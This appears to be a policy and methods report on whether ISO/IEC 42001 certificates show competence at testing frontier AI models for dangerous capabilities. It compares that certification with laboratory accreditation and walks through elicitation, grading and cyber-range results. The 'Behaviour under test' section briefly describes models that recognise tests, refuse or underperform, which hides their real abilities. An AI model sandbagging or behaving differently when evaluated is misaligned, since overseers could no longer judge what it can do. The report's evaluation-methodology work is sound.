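Anthropic was one of the first frontier developers to obtain an AI management system certificate. Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited, issued the certificate. The announcement does not state the certificate's scope and directs readers to the company's Trust Center for a copy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for the certification, created or renewed on 21 October 2025, but the entry does not state the scope either.

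Anthropic also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. This suggests that the certificate's scope covers those products. Readers cannot tell from the page whether it also covers the teams that test new models for dangerous capabilities.

According to the announcement, the certificate independently validates a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An audit could support much of this claim. If Anthropic's statement of applicability includes the verification and validation control, as seems very likely, the auditors will have looked for defined measures and evidence that staff used them. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not grade the rigour of tests, so "rigorous" is Anthropic's own description. The certificate was also issued about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was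 published, so the final rules on auditors' training and experience did not exist when Schellman carried out the audit.

Cloud companies describe their certificates by product. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers customers to the certificate, which Schellman also issued, for a list of covered services. Microsoft's certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Azure AI Foundry Models includes OpenAI's models as offered through Azure. The certificate is reasonable evidence of how Microsoft manages that service, but it is not an audit of how OpenAI develops or tests the models.

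It is less clear whether OpenAI has its own certificate. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists the company as a holder, alongside AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and IBM. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which products are in scope for two other ISO/IEC standards, on information security and privacy, and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained a certificate after that date, the table may omit one it already held, or CEPA may be mistaken.

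CEPA's list includes no specialist frontier evaluator, but this is only weak evidence that none has a certificate, because the list contains only a few very large companies. A relying party can ask the certification body about a particular evaluator. The body must confirm whether a certificate is valid and give its scope, the standard and the client's location. In exceptional cases, the client can have some of this information withheld, such as for security reasons, and an evaluator that handles dangerous material might well ask for that.

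### Marks, labels and "double tests"

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every AI management system certificate to include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids using a management-system certification mark on a product or its packaging, or in any other way that readers might take to mean that a product conforms to a standard.

Another of its rules bars a certification body from letting clients put the body's marks on laboratory test, calibration or inspection reports. Since ISO/IEC 17025 treats any body that performs testing as a laboratory, a report on a model's dangerous capabilities is most naturally a laboratory test report. An evaluator could display the certifier's mark on its website, subject to the certifier's conditions, but should leave it off the capability reports it gives developers or regulators.

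This rule covers marks, and the text does not specifically address a plain sentence in a test report that mentions the evaluator's certificate. Such a sentence still falls under more general rules, which forbid the client to make misleading statements about its certification, use it to imply that the certification body certifies a product, service or process, or suggest that it applies to activities outside its scope. The client could probably write "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" if the scope included the evaluations, but it could not write "Results from an ISO/IEC 42001 certified evaluation", because no one has certified the evaluation.

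A certification body has to act against misuse. Its options include demanding a correction, suspending or withdrawing the certificate, publicising the violation and going to court. Surveillance audits must also review how the client uses marks and refers to its certification. Between audits, enforcement depends largely on somebody noticing misuse and complaining, and customers who misread a certificate are unlikely to do so.

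ISO states in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that a product certification scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "to avoid double tests". On first reading, this may seem to mean that the certificate can replace a test of the product.

That reading is hard to support. The passage refers to clause 7.4.5 of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Under that clause, a certifier may rely on evaluation results from before a client applied only if it takes responsibility for them and satisfies itself that the body that produced them was suitable. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit produces findings about a management system. A product certifier that needs to know whether a developer has a working process for handling incidents could accept the certificate and skip that part of its own assessment. It could not use the certificate to avoid repeating a capability test, because an ISO/IEC 42001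 audit need not include one. The passage would have been clearer if it had said "double audits".

The same introduction says that a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17030, applies to marks of conformity on AI products, processes or services. Such a mark would come from the product scheme, not the management-system certificate.

### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The European Union had to decide whether ISO/IEC 42001 was adequate for Article 17 of its AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains that systems developed in accordance with European harmonised standards have a legal presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published references to those standards. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose would have saved the standards bodies years of drafting.

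European standards bodies wrote a new standard for the EU AI Act instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up an AI management system, but considers its goals and definitions "not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires. The AIQI Consortium similarly says that ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about an organisation's practices and processes, while the Act focuses on the development and deployment of individual AI systems and on product safety.

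According to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), Article 17 of the EU AI Act calls for design, verification and validation for each AI system, and existing management standards do not match the article's list of obligations as written. BSI sells certification and gains from another standard to certify against, but its reading agrees with the Commission's. The law firm Freshfields adds that ISO/IEC 42001 gives too little guidance on several other duties under the Act, including conformity assessment, CE marking and cooperation with authorities. It also finds that some ISO/IEC 42001 requirements, such as top management's duty to demonstrate leadership, have no equivalent in the Act.

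Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, produced the new standard, EN 18286:2026, which was called prEN 18286 in draft. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published to support the AI Act's implementation. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

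CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18286*, overlaps considerably with ISO/IEC 42001. An annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already has a certificate can reuse some of its work. It still has to meet the draft's additional requirements to benefit from the presumption of conformity. European regulators have therefore declined to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as sufficient evidence even of the kind of management they want from a provider, and treating it as evidence of skill at testing would be a much larger step.

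EN 18286 would not give a frontier evaluator the missing credential either, because it is for organisations that provide AI systems, and an evaluator that tests another company's model is not normally the model's provider. An evaluator that sold its AI grader as a product might use the standard if the grader counted as high-risk under the Act, but the standard would still cover only how the evaluator managed the grader.

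## What skill in dangerous capability testing consists of

An evaluator can follow its procedures exactly and still be wrong about a model, as in the example of the AI grader. To test a capability well, the evaluator has to choose the tasks, get the model to perform at its best, build the test environment, score what the model does and explain what the score means. These jobs take different kinds of knowledge, so a team that is excellent at one can be poor at another.

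*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, is still one of the fullest public descriptions of the work. It was published before the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The models of that time are long out of date, but testers can still make most of the mistakes it describes.

### From a threat to a task

A capability test starts from a worry, for example that a model could help someone with little training break into a hospital's network. The evaluator works out where such a person would get stuck and how the model could help, which the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling, and then writes tasks that measure that help. If the worry is about beginners, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. An expert's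 prompts would measure how useful the model is to experts, which may be quite different.

Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so the evaluator uses a substitute task and needs evidence that performance on it tracks the dangerous capability. A weak evaluator doesn't gather that evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives two examples of substitutes that could mislead in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon. A capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden "flag" on a target computer, may measure skill at puzzles instead of skill at attacking. Either test would produce a precise score, and a reader could not see the problem from the score alone.

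AISI changed its cyber tests for roughly this reason. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, but that these were not realistic or complex enough and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI then built its own ranges with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

The tasks also have to cover the whole threat, because a model can be strong in one part of a field and weak in another. Irregular tested individual skills with a set of tasks called Atomic Challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. A tester who looked only at evasion would have seen almost no improvement.

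Tasks also go out of date. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt around vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The older vulnerabilities may have been easier. The model's training data may also have included some of them, so that part of the perfect score came from memory. The two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but an evaluator that kept using the old set could not distinguish this model from a much stronger one.

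A test can also be too hard. If every model scores zero, the evaluator gets no warning that one of them is close to succeeding. The AI Security Institute addresses this by giving partial credit, or by dividing a difficult task into smaller ones with milestones.

### Elicitation

Testers were already using most of the main elicitation methods before 2025. They can reword prompts, adjust settings such as output randomness, give the model extra training on similar tasks, or get around its safeguards. They can also build software around the model, called scaffolding or a harness, that supplies tools and helps it recover from errors. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which presents the consultancy Booz Allen's own tests of AI as an attacker, concludes that evaluating a model in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen gains from demand for cyber defence, but AISI's practice supports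 this conclusion, since it uses scaffolding when it looks for the upper limit of a model's abilities.

The number of attempts also matters, because testers who run different numbers of attempts could easily publish opposite findings about the same model. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a single attempt will fail 70% of the time. The chance of seeing no success is 0.7³, or about 34%, with three attempts and under 3% with ten.

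Ten attempts per model is a small sample for comparing two models. If both versions of Mythos had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence by itself. The later version is probably better, though, because it also solved an industrial control range that no model had passed before.

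Running time can change a result just as much. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, Constantin reports. If AISI had stopped every run after 12 hours, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would have counted as failures. A 24-hour limit would have removed at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt within its budget, but AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

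Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later use for the test, the prompts may work only on those tasks. The usual precaution, which AISI follows, is to tune on one set of tasks and test on another.

No one has a reliable way to tell when elicitation is complete. In an early account, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would. A good evaluator therefore reports what it tried and for how long, so that readers can judge how much a low score means.

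### Subject expertise

A tester can be good at running language models without being able to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that a developer's tests be repeated by people who combine technical skill in AI with knowledge of the risk being tested, such as a biologist for biological risks or a security specialist for cyber risks.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find the fault in a failed experiment. A biologist knows which faults a first-year graduate student would spot and which take years of practice to recognise. An evaluator without that knowledge might build the whole test from easy faults, and a high score would then cause unwarranted alarm.

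Experts also help set baselines, the scores of people or other models used to judge whether a result is high. In what AISI calls a human uplift study, testers compare people who have AI assistance with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Testers have to decide how much time participants get, how skilled they should be and how they are rewarded for doing well. If the group without AI has little reason to try, the model will seem to help more than it does.

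Even a large evaluator may not have all this knowledge on its own staff. AISI described its team as one of the largest in the world before 2025, yet it built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and had the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, review the design. In a testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI also credits the firm with expertise in designing and building ranges for its earlier research. Borrowing expertise is no reason to mark an evaluator down, but if a small firm offers tests in both biology and cybersecurity, a relying party would do well to ask who supplied the knowledge of each field.

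### Building and checking the test environment

Faults in the test environment can make a model look more or less capable than it is. If a tool the model needs is broken, the model will fail at a task it could have done. If someone has left a password in a file by mistake, the model may succeed at a task that should have been too hard.

When outside testers repeat a developer's evaluations, they often discover errors in the test setup or find that small changes in the prompt alter the score, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A methodology review, in which experts examine the test's design without running it, cannot catch errors that appear only when the test is run.

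Experienced testers make these errors too. OpenAI reports that Irregular intended to run a set of capture-the-flag tests without internet access, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet.

Zero Energy was unusually hard to check because AISI did not plant a way in. When a range has a planted route, the builders can follow it to confirm that it works. Without one, they may not know whether the range can be solved. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could not have told whether it failed because it was too weak or because the range was impossible. The successes of the two Astra models showed that the range could be solved, at least with the access the models had.

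Testers also have to decide how to count broken runs. AISI started 12 runs with GPT-6 Astra, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut one of them short. AISI reported success in all 11 completed runs. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would have understated the model's ability. But discarding every run that ends early could overstate it, because some runs might end early when the model itself breaks something it needs. Testers therefore have to read the logs to find out why a run stopped.

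### Grading

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade, since the model either finds the flag or does not. Multiple-choice questions are also easy to grade, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) considers open-ended questions much more informative. Experts write a rubric listing what a correct open-ended answer must contain, and a language model uses it to grade the answers. AISI calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts.

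Calibration can fail as the hypothetical evaluator's did, when a single agreement percentage hides that the grader misses every success. A competent evaluator separately counts the real successes the grader misses and the failures it wrongly passes. It also checks that the rubric rewards the essential parts of an answer. If the rubric mostly rewards background facts, a model can earn a high mark for a plan that would not work.

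A score also leaves out how the model reached it. According to Thesis9, AISI found that both Astra models treated Zero Energy as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. It may matter more for forecasting than the number of successes, and it could be discovered only by examining what the models did during the runs.

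### Behaviour under test

A model may behave differently in a test than in use. It might refuse because the task looks harmful, or respond differently because it recognises the test as artificial. Before 2025, the AI Security Institute was concerned that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular evaluations. In each case, the low score looks like a lack of ability.

Skilled evaluators check whether a score reflects what the model can do. They read the transcripts to judge whether the model tried, and check whether it does well on easier tasks that need the same skill. They can also make the test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that access to the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) can help to separate refusals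 and apparent underperformance from real limits. This evidence is not conclusive, because the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the model's behaviour.

### What the Zero Energy result means

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had beaten the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The institute also had to explain what the result implied, and three conditions of the test complicated that explanation.

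AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which was the right choice for measuring ability. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who left the safeguards on could have measured mostly refusals and might have concluded that the newer model was less capable. To explain what the result means for the public version, an evaluator needs to know which protections the developer normally applies and which were off during the test.

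Zero Energy had automated security controls but, like AISI's earlier ranges, no active defenders, so the result is not evidence that the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given defenders time to react. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in automated defence, and its experiment did not test Astra on Zero Energy, so the figures are weak evidence of how far Astra's success rate would fall. But together with Irregular's 52% for evasion, they are good reason to expect active defenders to make some difference.

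The third condition was the result of a misconfiguration, which gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with an attacker's foothold already in place, which security specialists call assumed compromise. The runs are still strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from such a position, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

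Noticing an error like this takes knowledge of networks. The models solved the range, so the error did not show in the final scores. Someone has to know which systems the models should be able to reach at the start, compare that with what they could actually reach, and then work out which conclusions still hold, including whether "broke into the network" is still a fair description.

The error also bears on OpenAI's risk rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the "Critical" level by inventing a new attack on a hardened target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a general aim. AISI considers its results supportive of the rating. They do support most of this criterion, since the models found a way through a well-defended network without human help. But the models began with a foothold in the network, so they did not carry out the attack from the start. Anyone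 relying on the test for that part of the definition should wait for runs that begin outside the network.

Other limits are harder to interpret. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 points out, this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for ability within the range. The result should not be read as a minimum for success against real companies, where the models would face conditions that the range left out.

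The numbers a tester chooses to report also affect readers' impressions. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median cost was $168. Some news coverage compared the five hours it took to solve the range with the five months AISI spent building it, though these are different tasks. Reporting the median along with the best run, as AISI did, lets careful readers correct such impressions.

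AISI tries to settle much of this before it sees a model. According to its early account, it documents and reviews the methods, scoring rules and expected form of the headline claims in advance, a practice known as preregistration. This makes it harder to adjust the claims to fit what the model does. Preregistration is less useful for unforeseen faults, when testers have to rely on their own judgement.

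### Different testers, different findings

Having several teams test the same model on the same tasks is the clearest way to find out how much a result depends on the tester. Proficiency tests for laboratories use a similar method. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises in which several teams tested the same models. Most published evaluations allow only a rougher comparison, because the tasks differ as well as the testers.

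AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could compromise a hardened network in every completed run, but Irregular found that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Someone who read only one of these reports could form a very different view of the model depending on which one it was.

The findings may be compatible. AISI's models started with unintended access, and Irregular's targets may have been more difficult. The testers may also have differed in elicitation or in how long they let the model run. The word "hardened" has no fixed meaning across the two tests, although OpenAI's definition of "Critical" depends on it. Both organisations would need to test the same target to separate these explanations.

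The Frontier Model Forum writes that there are no technical standards for frontier capability evaluations, so evaluators design and analyse their tests inconsistently and their results are hard to compare. Publication practices make comparison harder still. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. When two testers disagree, an outsider often can't tell whether one was less skilled or whether they measured different things.

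### Access and time

The developer controls much of what even a very good evaluator can find out. Charnock and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to a model, each of which affects the result.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the commercial version | Guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and usage limits may leave too few runs for reliable statistics |
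| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | The evaluator can find dangerous capabilities before release, especially with a version that does not refuse, but cannot look inside the model |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs | Scores can vary less from run to run |
| White-box | See all the internals and train the model further | The evaluator can use the widest range of elicitation methods |

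Evaluators benefit from information as well as access. An evaluator that sees the developer's internal results can check whether its own are suspiciously low. Partly for this reason, the AI Security Institute has asked for technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during testing. It has also asked for a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse requests.

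Time is often the tightest constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, for its lightest, fully automated testing, and several weeks for its most thorough testing. Evaluators have probably become faster, but experts still need time to probe a model by hand, and the pace of human uplift studies depends on how quickly people can work.

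AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. Twelve runs of median length would take about 185 hours one after another, and four days have only 96, so the institute must have run several at once. It could do this because the range was ready before the model arrived. OpenAI published its system card, which describes the model and its risks, on 17 November. An evaluator that found a setup error on the last day of testing would have had little chance to repeat the runs before then.

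Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or methods for getting past safeguards, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks with technical controls, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person, as other industries do. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the one the developer will release. This would give testers more time, but they would have to show that the two models were similar enough for the results to apply to the released model.

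## How laboratory accreditation examines testing competence

In fields such as food safety and electrical engineering, a laboratory usually demonstrates its testing competence by obtaining accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation body examines both the tests and the organisation that runs them. The standard is the closest thing frontier AI evaluators have to an established check on their competence, although it was not designed for dangerous capability evaluation.

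### What the assessors examine

Only one of the five requirement clauses in ISO/IEC 17025 covers management systems. The other four cover impartiality and confidentiality, legal structure, resources such as staff and equipment, and the testing process from choosing a method to reporting the results. A laboratory can meet the management clause by complying with the quality management standard ISO 9001, but it must still satisfy the other four. This option names only ISO 9001, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not by itself satisfy even the management clause.

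The assessment team includes technical assessors who know the kind of testing the laboratory does. *Securing testing, measurement or calibration services* (2018), a brochure from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), lists what they examine, including staff competence, the validity and appropriateness of the methods, the equipment, the test environment and the handling of test items. An older paper from NIST, the US standards agency, describes these assessors as "expert in the specific tests in which the customer is interested". In an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the certification body decides whether to bring in such an expert.

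Assessors also watch laboratory staff carry out tests, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. Accreditation bodies witness the work of management system certifiers too, but there the assessors watch auditors rather than testers. UKAS, for example, witnessed assessments in the UK, the US, China and India during its pilot for AI management system certifiers.

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator from earlier sections applies for accreditation for its cyber range tests, and the technical assessor has built such ranges. She asks two testers to run a model while she watches. She notices that the range cuts off every command after 30 seconds, which is too short for a network scan, and that the model gives up after three scans fail. The testers have followed the written procedure, which specifies 30 seconds, so a management-system auditor would probably have found nothing wrong. The assessor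 would ask why the evaluator chose that limit and how a longer one would affect the scores.

The assessor would also ask how the evaluator validated its automatic grader. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that develops its own method must validate it for its intended use. The evaluator could offer only the agreement percentage, which doesn't show how many successes the grader missed, and an assessor who knew the field would not accept that.

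The standard requires laboratories to authorise people for specific activities, such as carrying out a method, validating it or interpreting the results. An employee authorised to run the range could not take over grading virology answers without separate authorisation. An assessor can pick a past report, look up who did each part of the work and ask for evidence that they were competent to do it.

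Accreditation covers only the tests in its scope. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026), issued to a metrology laboratory in Alaska, attests to technical competence "for a defined scope" and refers readers to a list of specific services. The certificate and schedule that Standards Malaysia (2026) issued to a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur run to 20 pages. A comparable schedule for a frontier evaluator might list "success rate of AI agents on simulated company networks" and leave out biology.

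Between assessments, accredited laboratories take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons with one another. According to ILAC, they must do this regularly to keep demonstrating their competence. ISO/IEC 17025 itself requires such comparisons only where suitable ones are available, and frontier AI evaluation has few of them.

### The accreditation world's own statements

ISO, ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), ILAC's former counterpart for certifiers, state in their *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on the Management Systems Requirements of ISO/IEC 17025* (2017) that a laboratory fulfilling ISO/IEC 17025 meets "both the technical competence requirements and management system requirements" for consistently delivering technically valid results. They add that the standard's management requirements operate generally in line with the principles of ISO 9001.

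NIST's *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on 17025* explains that the three organisations first signed the text in June 2005 to correct the belief that accredited laboratories did not operate a recognised quality management system. That belief is almost the opposite of the confusion about AI certificates. The communiqué establishes that laboratory accreditation covers management, but it does not address whether a management certificate covers testing.

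In a brochure for governments and regulators, ILAC (2016) states that ISO 9001 certification shows that a laboratory has a quality management system but "does not address technical competence". In its 2018 brochure for buyers, ILAC states that accredited ISO 9001 certification "does not, on its own, represent evidence" that a laboratory can test accurately and reliably. It adds that an accredited laboratory may hold an ISO 9001 certificate for functions such as accounting or marketing.

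ILAC represented the bodies that accredit laboratories, so it had an interest in persuading buyers to insist on laboratory accreditation. It was also writing about ISO 9001, years before ISO/IEC 42001 existed. But its reason applies to both standards, since certifiers audit both under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and neither audit requires them to establish that the holder's test results are right. ISO/IEC 42001 does have a control on verifying and validating AI systems, which arguably makes certification to it better evidence than ISO 9001 certification of how well an evaluator looks after its own AI tools.

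### How IT security laboratories added their own rules

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories of every kind, so it cannot specify what a good tester in each field needs to know. Some fields have supplements to it. One is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, 2021), which is for laboratories that evaluate the security of IT products under the Common Criteria, an international set of security criteria published as ISO/IEC 15408. It follows the clause numbers of ISO/IEC 17025 and adds requirements where the field needs them.

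The document requires the laboratory to review each evaluator's competence every year, separately for each test method the evaluator may conduct. A supervisor, or someone the laboratory director appoints, also observes each evaluator at work every year, and the supervisor and the evaluator sign the record. The laboratory has to retrain evaluators when the criteria or the evaluation methodology change, when new activities are defined for a particular technology, or when they take on new duties. The document refers to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 19896-3, for the required knowledge and skills.

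AI management system auditors, by comparison, qualify through years of work, hours of training and supervised audits. Both standards let a team pool its knowledge of particular technologies. The main difference is that the Common Criteria rules tie a person's competence to a method, so an evaluator who is excellent at reviewing source code is not automatically considered competent to look for weaknesses in a smart card.

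These rules leave room for leniency, because the annual observer is a colleague and attending a conference can count as training. An accreditation body has to judge whether the laboratory's reviews are meaningful, which is another reason it needs assessors who know the field.

Several other rules would suit frontier evaluation well:

- Networks used for testing must be isolated so that nothing outside influences the results. Irregular's accidental internet connection would have breached a rule like this.
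- Nobody may evaluate a product that they helped develop or gave consulting services for, and the evaluator's organisation may not be the developer's. A developer's own safety team could not qualify under an equivalent rule.
- The laboratory must keep a security manual and name someone responsible for its security.

ISO/IEC also notes that a laboratory can lose its recognition as proficient after a significant change in key technical staff. At a small AI evaluation firm, two or three people may have most of the skill at elicitation. If they left to work for a developer, the firm's tests could become much worse even though its procedures stayed the same.

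An agreed methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, gives the Common Criteria a large advantage over capability evaluation because assessors can compare what a laboratory does with what the methodology requires.

### Methods that change within months

One objection to accreditation is that it moves too slowly for AI. Accreditation bodies and standards committees are used to methods that last for years. ETRI, a Korean research institute, reports that ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international overview of AI system testing, took more than five years of effort. When the UK government considered ways to assure the quality of AI assurance firms, it worried that standards for certifying assurance processes could be too static for the field and that the cost could put smaller firms at a disadvantage, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*.

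According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore has proposed a more specific standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) for generative AI. It is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. But any standard that named particular tasks or tools would be out of date almost immediately.

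The usual remedy is a flexible scope, which ISO/IEC 17011 allows accreditation bodies to grant. A fixed scope lists a particular version of each method, whereas a flexible scope describes a type of test and lets the laboratory change the details, provided it validates each change and keeps an up-to-date list of its methods. An evaluator with a flexible scope for cyber range tests could add a new range without waiting for its next assessment. At that assessment, the technical assessor would examine how the evaluator had shown that the new range worked.

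Flexible scopes solve most of the problem of speed, but they make the accreditation body rely partly on the laboratory's procedure for approving its own changes, which is closer to what a management-system audit examines. The technical assessor therefore has to look closely at some of the changes themselves, and should visit more often than in a field that changes more slowly. The Alaskan laboratory's certificate lasts about 13 months and the Malaysian laboratory's lasts five years. Five years would be far too long for a frontier evaluator unless the accreditation body visited frequently during that time.

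Accreditation can begin in adversarial fields while attack methods are still changing. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reports that a growing number of laboratories are qualified to run standards-based tests of biometric systems. One area of growth is injection attack detection, which tests whether a system can detect that an attacker has replaced the camera's image with a fake one. Attackers keep improving in this field too, although its tests address a much narrower question than whether an AI model could help with a cyberattack.

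### Too few assessors

An accreditation body would have to find people who can judge a capability evaluation and do not work for the evaluator or a competitor. UKAS had to invite outside technical experts to help with AI management systems, which is an easier subject to staff. The shortage is worse for biology. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that few people are proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations.

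However, few assessors are needed. If ten evaluators each needed four days a year from a cybersecurity specialist, the total would be 40 days, or about two months of one person's working time. An accreditation body could borrow specialists from a government institute or a university, without creating a new profession. It would need a few people per field so that nobody had to assess a former employer.

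Finding independent assessors is harder than finding enough of them. An assessor from a rival evaluator would see its competitor's best elicitation methods, and one from a developer would learn how the evaluator plans to test that developer's next model. In other industries, accreditation bodies handle such conflicts through confidentiality agreements and by letting the laboratory object to an assessor. Frontier evaluation is such a small field that some objections would be hard to resolve.

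### No model with a known score

A laboratory that measures lead in water can check its result on a sample with a known amount of lead. Nobody knows the true capability of a frontier model, so an evaluator cannot check its result this way. This is the most serious technical obstacle to examining evaluators' competence, because when their results differ, it is difficult to tell which evaluator is skilled.

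Besides using reference samples, a laboratory can validate a method under ISO/IEC 17025 by varying the conditions to see how much the result changes, by comparing the method with others, or by comparing results with other laboratories. Thurnherr and colleagues write that an evaluation is easier to verify if its developers have documented it well and other researchers have replicated it. An evaluator can do all of this today, so it has little excuse for never having tried a second set of tools on the same model.

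Proficiency tests compare laboratories' results, often using the score z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser treats as correct, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction normally counts as a failure. If the organiser doesn't know the true value, it can use the participants' median as X, but a laboratory can then score well while sharing an error with most of the others.

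Suppose five evaluators test the same model on the same network attacks. The model can solve 70% of the attacks when given good tools, but only evaluator E provides them. With σ set at 10 percentage points, the scores depend heavily on the choice of X.

| Evaluator | Reported success rate | z if X is the median (24%) | z if X is the highest checked result (66%) | z if X is the true value (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
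| A | 20% | −0.4 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| B | 22% | −0.2 | −4.4 | −4.8 |
| C | 24% | 0.0 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| D | 26% | 0.2 | −4.0 | −4.4 |
| E | 66% | 4.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Judged against the median, the four poor evaluators pass and the only good one fails. Chemists face this problem too, but it is worse in AI evaluation because most elicitation mistakes push the score in the same direction.

The direction of the error also suggests that the highest score, once checked, is a better reference value. A genuine success proves that the model has the ability, even if many other testers failed to get one. The organiser can check the successes behind that score for leaked passwords and similar faults, then treat the remaining successes as a minimum for the model's capability. In the example, this gives almost the same verdicts as the true value. It fails only when every laboratory has missed the ability,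 in which case no comparison between them could have revealed it.

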